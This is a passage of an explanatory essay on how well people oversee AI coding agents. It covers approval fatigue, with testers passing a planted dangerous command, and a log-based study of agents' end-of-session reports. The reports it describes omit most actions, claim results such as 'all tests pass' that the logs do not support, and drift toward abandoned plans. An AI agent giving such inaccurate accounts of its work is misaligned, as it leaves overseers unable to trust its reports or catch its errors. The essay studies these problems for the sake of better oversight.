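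This could be a change from approving every step to watching for trouble, which would be a reasonable response to evidence that most steps are harmless. It could also reflect differences between users, because people who distrust an agent may stop using it before they become experienced. Claude Code originally asked for approval of each action by default, so some users may have turned off these requests only because they disliked the interruptions.

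### Approving commands without reading them

If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, an agent that asks before every command raises 999 false alarms for each true one, and people are likely to stop examining its requests.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. A perfect reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe, so this rate alone doesn't show that users are careless. The company got more informative evidence from an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

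The testers had less to lose than a developer would, because the code wasn't theirs and nothing dangerous would actually run. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Anthropic also had an interest in showing that people review badly, since it published the result to support replacing these requests with an automatic check. Still, the catch rate was so low that approval by tired users is clearly a weak safeguard.

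People review plans more closely than individual permission requests. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval, compared with 3% of permission requests. Plans come up less often, and users can compare them with what they wanted. To judge a command, users may need to work out technical effects they hadn't thought about.

People who carefully check one part of an agent's work may not check the rest. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who used coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. A command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code, so reviewing the code would not reveal the damage.

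Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. They may have used agents more, which would give them more chances to hear of incidents and more requests to approve. Even so, knowing about the danger was evidently not enough to make them review actions closely.

In more than half of the answers about what would justify greater autonomy, people asked for agents with limits on what they can do, actions that users can observe, or changes that users can undo. These requests make sense under the reliance rule. An action that is easy to undo has a small *L*, so the user can accept it from a less reliable agent and save their attention for actions that are hard to undo.

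Users don't want constant questions either. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users, of whom 11 preferred the agent to check in at important milestones and two only when something risky or unexpected happened. But at a milestone, the user learns about the work mainly from what the agent writes.

### When the automation writes its own report

A coding agent usually ends its work with a message describing what it did. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared these messages with what the agents had actually done in 5,851 sessions from the *SWE-chat* collection, 83% of them with Claude Code.

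Each session left three records. The agent stated a plan in its messages or a task list, the surrounding software logged every action (355,942 in all), and the agent's final message served as its report. Because the agent did not write the log, the log could be used to check the plan and the report.

A language model split each report into separate claims. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich then matched claims to logged actions, first by looking for the same file or command name and then, where that failed, with the help of the language model. They calculated omission as

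omission = 1 − (logged actions that a claim matched / all logged actions).

In the 5,115 sessions with the necessary records, average omission was 0.906, so a report referred to about 9% of the agent's actions.

They also gave a language model only the report and asked it to list the kinds of action the agent must have taken, such as reading, editing or running a command. They scored this list with F1, which combines the share of listed actions that were right with the share of logged actions that the list covered. The average was 0.20, which they describe as recovering about a fifth of the log. That description is slightly generous, because in a typical session of 59 actions, a list of seven, all of the right kinds, would score 0.21 but cover only 12% of the log.

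The reports were about equally incomplete whether the work turned out well or badly. In sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, the omission rate was only 1.6 percentage points higher. Because nearly all the reports are incomplete, a developer can't treat an incomplete report as a sign that the work went badly.

### How much is missing

Some of the omission comes from how the study measured it. Each claim could match only one action, so "I updated all twelve test files" would count as one. A typical report made four claims, so with 59 actions in the log, even a perfectly accurate report could match at most 7% of them.

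The study also compared the last message of a session with every action in the session. A developer who made five requests would probably have received a message after each one, and the last might describe only the fifth. Someone who read all the messages would have learned more than the 9% suggests.

Some actions are also more important to report than others. A developer needs to know that an agent deleted a file, but doesn't need a list of the 40 files it read. About 0.3% of the logged actions matched a pattern for commands that are hard to reverse, such as deleting a whole folder. The study doesn't say how many of these the reports mentioned, which would be more useful to know than the overall omission figure.

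A more serious problem is that some reports described things the log did not support.

| Claim in the report | What the log contained |
|---|---|
| All tests pass | Searches through the test files, but no command that ran the tests |
| Changes sent to the shared copy of the code | Edits and a status check, but no command to send them |
| A request created to merge the changes | Commands that inspected earlier test runs, but none that created a request |

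Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could not establish how common such claims are. They asked the language model to judge whether the log supported each claim, then checked 99 of its judgments by hand. The model judged 67% of these claims to be supported and the human coder only 36%, so they drew no conclusions from the model's judgments. The 36% figure doesn't estimate the rate across all reports either, because the 99 claims came only from claims that simple matching could not settle.

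### Drifting back to the plan

The agents abandoned an average of 28% of the steps they had planned. Developers were no more likely to change the code after sessions that departed further from the plan, so abandoning steps was not a sign of failure. But when an agent departs from its plan, its report may describe the steps it planned rather than the steps it took.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich turned an agent's plan, log and report into sequences of action types and measured how much of the report's sequence appeared, in order, in each of the other two. Their index is the share found in the plan minus the share found in the log. Suppose an agent plans to read, edit and test, but only reads and edits, and then reports that it edited and tested. All of the report's sequence appears in the plan and half of it appears in the log, so the index is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

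The median index across 2,327 sessions was zero, so reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the work. But the index rose as the work departed from the plan, with a rank correlation of 0.55. When agents had largely abandoned their plans, their reports tended to resemble those plans.

Part of this correlation follows from the definitions. The index can be positive only when the agent departs from its plan, because if every planned step appears in the log in the right order, any part of the report that fits the plan must also fit the log. The positive values in the sessions with the largest departures are better evidence of drift than the correlation is, but they don't show that the agents meant to mislead anyone or that their claims about the results were false.

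### What this means for the operator

Lee and See's advice on displays assumes that a designer decides what the operator sees. But an agent's report comes from the same process the operator is trying to judge, so one error can affect both the work and the report. If the agent mistakes searching the test files for running the tests, its report will contain the same mistake. The position-fix alarm on the Royal Majesty had a similar weakness.

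Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore recommend showing the report next to the plan and the log. An interface could link each claimed action to the command that carried it out, and each claimed result, such as "all tests pass", to the command that checked it. It could also mark claimed results that no command checked and show which planned steps the agent skipped.

This is good advice, but nobody in the study used such an interface. Showing people the raw log is not enough. In three user studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, cited by Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, people found basic logs cumbersome to check, and an interface designed to help them find errors raised their confidence more than their accuracy. Linking each claim to its evidence would leave less to read. To test whether it helps people catch errors, a trial would have to include false claims and count how many of them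 people caught.

The findings also come only from coding, where the log is complete and a test can often show whether the work is correct. An agent that negotiates a contract or plans a trip may not leave such clear evidence, so its user would depend more on the agent's report.

### What rules and standards ask for

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, detect malfunctions, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. These duties were to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that came into force in July 2026 postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses listed in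 the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, but an ordinary coding agent falls into neither group.

The abilities listed in Article 14 match the research fairly well, but the article sets no standard for how often a person must catch an error. Being aware of overreliance also seems to protect people only weakly, given how the developers who knew of incidents behaved.

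Rules for remotely supervised ships are less advanced. The International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, has been drafting a code for autonomous ships that covers human factors as well as system design. The code is voluntary and was scheduled for adoption in May 2026.

Nuclear regulators have more detailed guidance. Staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission review control room designs using NUREG-0700, a long set of guidelines on displays, alarms and controls. Reviewers can find an alarm that operators can't hear or a mode indicator they can't see from where they sit, two of the faults on the Royal Majesty's bridge. They are less able to predict whether operators will still act on what they see after years without a failure. In Anthropic's experiment, most of the testers approved the dangerous commands even though they were in plain view.
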